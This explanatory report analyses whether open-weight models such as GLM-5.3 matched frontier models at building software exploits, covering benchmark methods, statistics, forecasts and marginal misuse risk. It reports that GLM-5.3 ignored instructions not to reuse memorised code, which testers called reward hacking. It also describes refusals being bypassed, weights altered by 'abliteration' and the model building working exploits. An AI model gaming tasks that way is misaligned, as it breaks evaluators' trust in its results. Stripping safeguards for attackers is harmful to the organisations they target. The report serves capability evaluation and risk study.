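GLM-5.3 did better than the old trend implied, coming within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index in less than five months. As a possible explanation, Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as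 in the one before. That pattern rests on only two comparisons, and both depend on where each era is taken to begin. It is still a good reason to expect open-weight models to catch up faster than they did in 2023, but it is weak evidence that the time will halve again.

#### Training on a rival's outputs

A company can copy a capability more easily if it can question the leading model. Through distillation, a weaker model can learn a solution from a stronger model's answers without having to discover it. American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, grants that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own, but argues that distillation makes the last and most expensive part of the gap much cheaper to close.

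Claims about particular models are harder to assess. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios reported the claim as unproven and got no response from Z.ai. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 54 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which left enough time for distillation but not much. Similar answers would be weak evidence, because models can resemble each other if they learned from the same public text, including text that other chatbots wrote. Records of accounts that sent the stronger model huge numbers of systematic questions would be much better evidence, but the company that runs that model holds them, and it is usually the accuser.

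If distillation explains much of how quickly rivals have caught up recently, stricter controls would lengthen the next lag, as would selling the leading model to fewer people. Sequoia expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. Without stolen access, a rival could not have trained on Mythos Preview's outputs in April or May, because only Anthropic's chosen partners could use the model. For someone who believes distillation explains most of the recent speed, this is another reason to measure the lag from June.

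#### Further training and chips

Z.ai's model card gives a different reason for the speed. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training, the training done after a model has learned from a huge body of text. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3, announced 59 days later, scored 54.4. A forecaster who had waited for Z.ai to build a new base model, usually the slow and expensive part, would have missed this improvement.

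It's less clear whether Z.ai intended the improvement. The model card calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Both can be true, since a company may train for one skill and be surprised by how much it improves, or by progress in a related skill such as exploitation. If the gains came mostly from deliberate practice, rivals can repeat them whenever they choose. General training, if that was the main source, may improve hacking ability even at a company that isn't trying to do so.

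A shortage of chips, by contrast, slows rivals down, because a company with less computing power can run fewer experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. IAPS wants the American government to enforce its chip export limits more strictly, which could lengthen the lag, while smuggling or better Chinese chips could shorten it. The GLM-5.3 case suggests that a developer short of chips can still improve an existing model quickly.

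More computing power also improves a model's results after training. IAPS cites tests by AISI in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its results by up to 59 percent. In Z.ai's figures for ExploitGym, a test of building exploits for real flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Fable 5 solved 181 when given two hours per task. With six hours they solved 130 and 247, which widened the gap from 76 tasks to 117. Two models that look equal in a short test may therefore be further apart when given a larger computing budget.

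#### A decision not to publish

A developer may match a capability without releasing the weights. Alibaba has published many models, but Epoch lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. The security company 360 Technology announced in June that it had built its own version of Mythos, but such a claim should not count as a match until outsiders can test the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, but a longer delay would have lengthened the lag without any change in the model.

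Governments could also stop a release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether the Chinese leadership will license a model as capable as Mythos, restrict access to it or let companies publish it. A forecast about open-weight models has to include the chance of a ban. Past lags don't reflect that chance, because no ban stopped China's leading developers from publishing their strong models.

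### How the forecasts of 2026 turned out

Several people have estimated how soon rivals will match Anthropic's best models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, commentators commonly put open-weight models six to nine months behind. IAPS assumed a seven-month lag and wrote that adversaries could match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos by November "or sooner". On 5 May, Amodei guessed that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. In June, Elon Musk wrote that a Chinese rival to Fable 5 would probably come in the first quarter of 2027, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it wouldn't take that long. Shen, who reported the exchange in the South China Morning Post, interpreted Tang's reply as a forecast that such a model could arrive before the end of the year.

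| Forecast | What would arrive | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Common estimate, April | Open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| IAPS, spring | Rival equal to Opus 4.6 | by September 2026 |
| IAPS, spring | Rival equal to Mythos | by November 2026 |
| Amodei, 5 May | Chinese model with the most dangerous hacking abilities | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| Tang, June | Chinese rival to Fable 5 | by December 2026 |
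| Musk, June | Chinese rival to Fable 5 | January to March 2027 |

The clearest result is that GLM-5.2 reached Opus 4.6's level of hacking on 16 June, according to both AISI and CAISI, two and a half months before September began. IAPS had technically allowed for this by writing "by September", but it assumed too long a lag. It had applied an estimate of how far behind Chinese models were in general to hacking, where GLM-5.2 was about four months behind.

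The forecasts about Mythos depend on what counts as a match. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing for Anthropic on 29 September, said that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and named GLM-5.3. By that standard the match came at the end of August, more than a month before the earliest date in the common estimate and before the whole of Amodei's range. Epoch's index supports a stricter reading. On 16 October, more than six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model was still five points below it. By that standard, neither the common estimate nor Amodei's had yet failed. (CAISI's tests in September also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, a title that doesn't require equality with Mythos.)

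Fable 5 shows the same difficulty more clearly. On 16 July, five weeks after it went on sale, Moonshot announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3, and promised performance close to Fable 5's. Fortune (2026) reported that an Arena.AI ranking put Kimi K3 first among all models. Analysts had not expected such a powerful Chinese model until early 2027, according to Fortune's launch-day article. If general ability is the test, Musk's forecast was at least five months too late, and Tang was right with months to spare.

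Kimi K3 was far behind Fable 5 at building exploits. CAISI measured it at 32 percent on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2 but less than half of the 78 percent that Z.ai lists for Fable 5. Kimi K3's launch was therefore little evidence against Amodei's May guess, which was about the most dangerous hacking abilities, because Kimi K3 did well mostly at other things. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) nonetheless placed the guess beside the launch "ten weeks later", as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. GLM-5.3 was better evidence a month after Kimi K3, because it had closed much of the gap on exploits.

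Tang's forecast also deserves less credit than an outsider's would. Z.ai was building one of the candidates, and Axios quoted Tang as expecting the company to have a rival to Fable before the end of the year. As a founder, Tang knows things that outsiders don't, but also has a product to promote. The warning that open-weight models could "soon" equal Mythos, which MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* attributed to AISI in June, can't be scored because it gives no date.

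Even on the generous reading, these forecasts are poor evidence of who forecasts well. They mostly concern the same few releases by two companies, so a single late or early launch would have changed several results. They do suggest that a range starting six months out and spanning six months or more was too confident. In spring 2026, a forecaster could have found Epoch's estimate of a three-month lag in general ability and IAPS' estimate of seven months. A more cautious forecaster would have spread the probability of an open-weight equal to Mythos Preview from July 2026 to mid-2027, with perhaps a fifth of it before September, and would have specified in advance whether a model five points short on Epoch's index counted as equal.

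## Testing what a rival's model can do

Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the test. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, it was level with the best closed models on CyberGym, at 84.5 percent, but scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. The benchmarks cover different stages of an attack, and warnings about misuse mostly concern the stage that ExploitBench covers.

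### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

CyberGym gives a model the code of a real program and a description of a flaw that someone has already found and fixed. The model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which typically crashes the program. An analysis on the website Noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, counts 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points over Fable 5 is therefore about 11 tasks, which could easily be chance.

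Triggering a flaw falls far short of carrying out an attack. A crash proves that something is wrong with a program, but many crashes are harmless or duplicate one another. Noze points out that in the CyberGym paper, manual checking reduced 759 crashes to nine confirmed new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

ExploitBench tests the step after the one CyberGym tests, which is turning a known flaw into control of the program. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built it at Carnegie Mellon University with the security company Bugcrowd, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets both the faulty version and the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. Software checks how far the model gets through five tiers.

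| Tier | What the model has managed to do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the faulty code |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw |
| 3 | Gain limited control inside the sandbox, an area of memory that V8 walls off |
| 2 | Get out of the sandbox |
| 1 | Take over the V8 process, at best running any code it likes |

CyberGym tests only as far as tier 4. Cheng and colleagues found that every language model they compared reached that tier on ExploitBench, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview reliably escaped it. A model can therefore match the best models on CyberGym but score far below them on ExploitBench, as GLM-5.3 did.

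*ExploitGym* (2026) introduced a benchmark that covers more kinds of software. It contains 898 real flaws, of which 520 are in widely used open-source programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. A model succeeds if it retrieves a secret value that it could reach only by running unauthorised code. Testers can switch the usual defences on or off. The baseline runs allowed two hours per task with the defences off, so the figures overstate what would work against a well-configured computer.

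### What a percentage on ExploitBench counts

The benchmark gives credit for partial progress toward an exploit, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 percent doesn't mean that it broke into 54 percent of its targets. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32 percent on the same benchmark, although the model completed no exploits. Other published figures count only complete exploits, and they can count them in two ways.

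| Model | Source of the figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Average progress | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Attempts that ended in a complete exploit | 50 of 410 (12.2%) |
| Mythos Preview | Fasano and colleagues | Attempts that ended in a complete exploit | 56 of 410 (13.7%) |
| Mythos Preview | Cheng and colleagues | Flaws exploited completely at least once in six attempts | 21 of 41 (51%) |
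| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Average progress | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Flaws exploited completely | 0 of 41 |

Mythos Preview cracked 51 percent of the flaws at least once in six attempts at each, and 13.7 percent of its individual attempts succeeded. The two figures are consistent. If each attempt had a 13.7 percent chance of success on every flaw, six attempts at each would be expected to crack about 24 of the 41 flaws at least once. The actual number was 21, and it should be a little below 24 because some flaws are harder than others. Either figure could accurately appear in a headline, so a reader has to know which one it is before comparing two models.

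Outsiders who checked Z.ai's scores got similar results. The company reported a score of 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and the British and American testers measured 24 percent.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In its assessments of other models, CAISI combines tasks from several benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task, its odds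 are 1 to 4, so a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 4, or a 71 percent chance.

A combined score is less likely than a single benchmark to be skewed by the quirks of one set of tasks. But it averages skills that may differ a great deal, as GLM-5.3's do, and its reliability depends on the underlying tests. The testers could run only a few of their tests on Kimi K3, so that model's overall score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

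Anthropic published its own evaluation on 29 September. Besides the 410 attempts on ExploitBench, Fasano and colleagues tested models on 100 tasks drawn at random from an internal benchmark called Binary Exploitation. GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 percent of them and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero in Anthropic's tests, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026).

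Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer. The researchers found other exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software. In a separate trial, they gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it built a working exploit from them. That took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

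These sessions rule out memorisation, which benchmarks do not, because nobody knew about the flaws beforehand. But they show only that specialists at Anthropic could get such a result from GLM-5.3, not how often they would succeed or how far someone without their training would get.

Anthropic also tested the safeguards and found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers then used "abliteration", which edits a model's weights to weaken its refusals, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. People who download the model get only the training. Anthropic therefore compared a model on its own with models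 that a company monitors, which is fair because that is what an attacker would face in each case.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, its set of simulated attacks in which each stage depends on the one before. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. It moved between machines on the simulated networks and repaired its own tools when they broke. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better, but *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* (Qazinform, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios and another leading closed model 12 of 12, each in its own assessment.

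The closed models did not take an identical test, and 13 scenarios is a very small sample. Three successes in 13 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 8 to 50 percent. Even 50 percent is far below nine in ten, so GLM-5.3 was well behind unless its scenarios were much harder.

#### Kimi K3 in July

On 23 July, three weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed none of the 41 exploits on ExploitBench, while the best American models averaged 20. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites that result as a reason to doubt the alarm over open-weight models.

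The difference between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is probably real. If Kimi K3 had shared GLM-5.3's 12.2 percent success rate, the chance of no successes in a single attempt at each of 41 flaws would have been about half a percent. Anthropic's result of zero for Kimi K3 also supports this. It was therefore right to conclude in July that Kimi K3 could not build complete exploits, but by the end of August this was no longer true of open-weight models in general.

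Kimi K3 still showed some ability to attack a network. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The designers deliberately gave that network weak spots, and taking it over depends more on persistence and planning than on building new exploits for hardened software. A model can fail completely at exploit development and still be able to take over a small, badly defended network once it is inside.

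### Why 50 and 56 out of 410 are hard to tell apart

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 percent of its attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 13.7 percent, a difference of 1.5 points. The standard error of that difference measures how much it would typically vary by chance if Anthropic ran the test again. If all the attempts were independent, it would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

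or 2.3 points. The observed difference is smaller than that, so the test gives almost no reason to think that Mythos Preview is better.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't prove that the models are equal. A real gap of 6 points would mean roughly 16 percent for Mythos Preview against 10 percent for GLM-5.3, which few people would call equal.

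The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 410 attempts consist of ten at each of 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, depending on how hard it is to exploit. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per flaw and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.5. The variance is then 5.5 times larger, so the 410 attempts provide only as much information as about 75 independent ones, and the standard error grows from 2.3 points to 5.5. Running a thousand attempts per flaw would reduce it only to 5.2, because there would still be just 41 flaws.

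That correction applies when estimating how the models compare on browser flaws in general. For these 41 flaws alone, 2.3 points is about right or slightly too high. Both models attempted the same flaws, so if the same ones were easy for both, comparing the models flaw by flaw would give a smaller error. That comparison requires the results for each flaw, which a tester should publish if they want outsiders to check a claim of parity.

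The Binary Exploitation result is weaker still. The newer Z.ai model solved four of 100 tasks and the model it was compared with solved six, a difference of 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 3. The improvement on GLM-5.2, which solved none, is also not certain from this benchmark alone. If the two Z.ai models were equally good, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all four successes went to the newer one.

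ExploitGym has far more tasks and gives a different result. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 898 tasks with two hours for each, and Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview solved 157. The rates are 11.7 and 17.5 percent, and the gap of 5.8 points, with a standard error of 1.7, is very unlikely to be chance. It could come from the way the tests were run, though, because Z.ai and Anthropic each tested their own model with their own tools. The scoring rules also matter a good deal. Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 if it gets credit for breaking in through a flaw other than the intended one. The claim that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview therefore rests largely on one benchmark about one piece of software, and this wider benchmark is evidence against it.

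### Parity with an April model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model GLM-5.3 may have matched, in April. By the time Anthropic published the comparison, Mythos 5 led GLM-5.3 by 23.6 points on ExploitBench, and GPT-6 Astra had almost finished Irregular's set of scenarios. A headline calling GLM-5.3 "Mythos-class" is defensible if it means the April model, but misleading if readers take it to mean the best model of the day.

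CAISI's four-month estimate is consistent with this. Four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 was mid-April, a week after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

When a rival's model lags the current frontier, defenders who can use the newest models benefit because they can look for flaws with a better tool than attackers have. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models spread. But an old hospital server doesn't become safer because OpenAI releases a better model than GLM-5.3. If Anthropic was right in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, an equally capable model made freely available in August would be dangerous for the same reasons, except where people had fixed the flaws in the meantime.

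Someone assessing a warning should therefore check whether it is about the current frontier or a fixed level of ability. The claim that rivals have caught up has to be tested against today's best models, but evidence about an April model is enough to support the claim that anyone can now download a model that builds exploits.

### What makes a test mislead

#### Answers from memory

Models learn from enormous amounts of public code, so a test on public software may partly measure memory. The firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs whose transcripts the firm examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. This comparison doesn't help someone find an unknown flaw, because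 the remembered copy contains the flaw too.

The 80 percent of successes that involved remembered code weren't necessarily worthless. In some runs the code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported something the model had already worked out. Closed models did the same in Irregular's tests. But the share is high enough that a score for finding planted bugs in popular software shouldn't count for much on its own.

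Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't stop it from using memorized answers, since they are stored in its weights. Telling it not to use memory doesn't work reliably either. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did so and reached the right answers that way. The firm calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good score while breaking the rules of the task.

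A better remedy is to use flaws that came to light after the model's training data ended. Cheng and colleagues did this with SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can steal simulated money from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They used 12 contracts that thieves had exploited since January 2026, so the test was very small. Mythos Preview took $35 million in the simulation, $15 million more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12. One or two contracts therefore accounted for most of the gap.

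Recent software fixes offer another source of fresh tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) used 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. (An N-day is a flaw that the software's maker already knows about.) Developers often write a fix before users receive it, and the median wait for these 18 was 19 days. In the meantime, anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can exploit it. Real attackers do this, so the test involves a realistic task and a real deadline. Anthropic chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it updates automatically, whereas companies typically take many weeks or months to repair their systems.

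Memorization is a less convincing explanation for results on ExploitBench. Some of the flaws it tests have public exploits, but for one of them Mythos Preview built an exploit that was much more reliable than any published version. Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had privately discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

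#### Weak elicitation and unequal budgets

Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, can determine whether a dangerous ability shows up in tests. On ExploitBench in May, one model other than Mythos Preview completed exploits, for two of the 41 flaws, but only inside a proprietary scaffold, the software that feeds a model its tasks and runs its tools. The benchmark also has a variant in which the software prompts a model to keep going if it gives up early. A tester who skips such help will underestimate what a patient attacker could do with the model.

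General programming tools matter as well. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. Users can run an open-weight model in any tool, including a rival's, so its performance in the developer's recommended set-up is a minimum, and attackers can improve on that set-up for as long as the weights exist.

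Elicitation can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's researchers are among the best in the world at getting models to write exploits, and a criminal with the same weights may be less successful.

Testers limit models in different ways, and each limit favours a different sort of model. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, ExploitGym usually allows two hours, and AISI's simulated networks allow 100 million tokens. A time limit penalises a slow model, even though an attacker could run it overnight. In Z.ai's ExploitGym runs, for example, extra hours helped Fable 5 more than GLM-5.3. A turn limit penalises a model that works in many small steps. For judging misuse, the most useful limit is probably money, because attackers pay for computing. A cheap model that fails nine times in ten may cost them less per success than an expensive one that fails half the time.

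Repeated attempts similarly raise the chance of success. At 12.2 percent per attempt, an attacker would have a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if the attempts were independent. But if some flaws are easy and others are practically impossible, repeating a failed attempt helps much less.

#### Refusals

A test of an open-weight model should measure what it can do once someone has removed its refusals, because attackers will remove them. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the monitoring and blocking around the American closed models before testing them, which made the comparison of abilities fair. But the public can't use the American models in that form, so their advantage over Kimi K3 for an ordinary criminal is smaller than the tests suggest, and Kimi K3 may even be more useful.

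#### Targets that don't fight back

A simulated network is usually easier to attack than a real one with a competent security team. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, doesn't penalize attackers for setting off alarms, and always has a route to the end. Because of these limits, UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten attempts, can attack small, weakly defended networks when somebody directs it and gives it initial access.

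A score for completing a task "at least once" has the same weakness. Nine failures have no consequences in a simulation, but in a real company any of them might alert someone. However, many real organisations have no security team watching, and an attacker who doesn't care which one they breach can try thousands. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to attacks on a well-run bank, but a better one to attacks on a small business.

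### Results that would confirm or refute a dangerous capability

The claim that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself has good support. ExploitBench checks complete exploits automatically on challenges built into V8. It repeats each challenge under different memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on one fixed memory address fails. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the most valuable confirmation would come from someone else repeating the test with the published weights, on flaws disclosed after August 2026 and with the usual defences on. If GLM-5.3 then succeeded on about one attempt in ten, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded under the same conditions, the claim would be hard to dispute. If GLM-5.3 failed on the new flaws, or the transcripts showed it repeating published exploits, there would be serious reason to doubt the claim.

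To test the claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, testers need to decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as equal. They might call the models equal if GLM-5.3's success rate is at least three quarters of Mythos Preview's. If both models succeed about 13 percent of the time, the test would need about 1,200 independent attempts per model to have a good chance of confirming that they are equal. That is about three times as many as Anthropic made, and the attempts should be spread over hundreds of flaws. Running both models on ExploitGym with the same tools and budget would be an obvious way to do this. If the gap of 105 to 157 remained, the claim of equality would be false for exploit-building in general, even if it held for V8.

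The claim that matters most to a hospital or a bank is that the model can complete an attack on a defended network. To show this, the model would have to succeed repeatedly, with no expert steering it, on a simulated network where people or software respond to alarms. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, which gives some support to a weaker version of this claim. A model that succeeded on "The Last Ones" but was caught early in every attempt once defenders were present would be dangerous mainly to organisations whose networks nobody monitors.

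Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability takes more work than showing that it has one, because a single success that other testers can reproduce proves the capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of attempts. To lower that upper limit to 1 percent, testers would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes, after removing the model's refusals and giving it good tools and plenty of time.

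## What a release adds to what people can already do

A model that builds exploits adds little danger if the people who would misuse it already have one just as good. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. To measure it, a tester has to compare what the same attacker can do, on the same task and budget, with every existing tool and with those tools plus the new model. Comparing the new model with no AI would exaggerate its effect, because attackers already had other models.

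For a whole population of attackers, the sum is

added harm = Σ (n′p′ − np)L

where n is the number of attacks a group attempts in a year, p is the share that succeed, L is the average loss from a success, and the dashes mark the values after the release. The sum runs over the different groups of attackers. Here are some invented figures for attacks on small businesses.

| Group | Break-ins a year before | Break-ins a year after | Added |
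|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2,000 × 1% = 20 | 3,000 × 2% = 60 | 40 |
| Criminal crews | 500 × 20% = 100 | 600 × 22% = 132 | 32 |
| State agencies | 50 × 60% = 30 | 50 × 61% = 30.5 | 0.5 |

Beginners account for more than half of the 72.5 extra break-ins, although they are still the least capable attackers. The state agencies already had good tools and gain almost nothing. A tester who measured only success rates and assumed that the number of attempts stayed the same would have found 30.5 extra break-ins, less than half the total.

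How much a release adds depends heavily on the attacker, so Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to describe the attacker before they run any tests. They would specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang finds that developers routinely leave these assumptions unstated or change them from case to case. As a result, two companies can both report a small marginal risk while assuming very different attackers.

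### Safeguards on downloaded models

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

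One of CAISI's tests seems to contradict SaferAI's result. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave the model ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench with no criminal purpose attached, it refused none of them. The two testers' results are probably consistent, if SaferAI's tasks also stated no bad intentions, because GLM-5.2 refuses most requests that state a malicious purpose, and few competent criminals would state one.

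CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the answers would have helped anyone. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document to take over someone else's AI agent. This protects people who use GLM-5.2 but doesn't stop them from using it to attack others.

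Both groups tested the refusals as Z.ai had trained them, but people who have a model's weights can remove its refusals. Only one person has to do this, because a single altered copy can spread to many users, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Z.ai wrote this framework jointly with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.) A beginner's access to an unrestricted model therefore depends mainly on whether someone skilled enough to make one shares it, and hardly at all on the beginner's own skill at removing refusals.

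Closed models would also lose their strongest safeguards if their weights were released. *CyberDualEval* (2026) recorded 5,614 refusals by closed models on hacking tasks. Of these, 5,586 (99.5 percent) came from the provider's filters or from the provider switching the user to another model, and the other 28 came from the model itself. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found the same pattern in most of its biology set-ups. These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a filter that acts first leaves the model no chance to refuse. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate. Even so, a closed model might be less cautious if its weights leaked.

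Closed models still belong in the comparison, since attackers can sometimes get past their safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If criminals can easily jailbreak a closed model, an equally capable open-weight model mostly adds privacy and a lower price, but if the closed model's safeguards work, the open-weight model adds the capability itself. Some closed models are easier to jailbreak than others, and a provider can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it.

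### Cost and skill

AISI compared the models' prices as well as their abilities. A run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $10,000 could buy about 118 runs with either Anthropic model, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

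Saving $39 a run matters to someone who attacks thousands of small firms and expects a little from each, but not to a gang that expects a $500,000 ransom from one carefully chosen company. A cheaper model therefore mainly raises n in the formula above. However, 8,400 runs earn an attacker nothing if they all fail, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far on the simulated network than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model even when it was released. The price comparison on short tasks covers only tasks that both models always solved, which are probably the easier ones. It also uses AISI's figures for advertised prices, while the real cost of running an open-weight model depends on who runs it.

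Even a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to the article *GLM-5.3* on the German site KIberblick. That allows a little over two bits per parameter, and compressing a model that heavily usually makes it less capable. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining such models takes expertise as well as hardware.

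That description is fair for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai also released. Flash has fewer than half as many parameters, and people downloaded it almost five times as often in the first days, according to Noze's *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic's specialists needed only about $20 to get a working exploit from Flash, so a beginner is more likely to lack skill than money.

The hardest factor to measure is how much skill an attacker still needs. AISI's simulated attacks begin with the model already inside the network, so they don't test whether a beginner could get that far. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but specialists ran all of their tests. An uplift trial, in which similar people attempt the same task with and without the model, would show how much a criminal of ordinary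 ability gains.

### What was already available

The added risk also depends on the skill in question. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced a month earlier, by less than 5 points at triggering known flaws and by 22 points at building exploits. A warning that GLM-5.3 would help people build exploits was therefore much better founded than a warning that it would help them trigger known flaws, which they could mostly do already.

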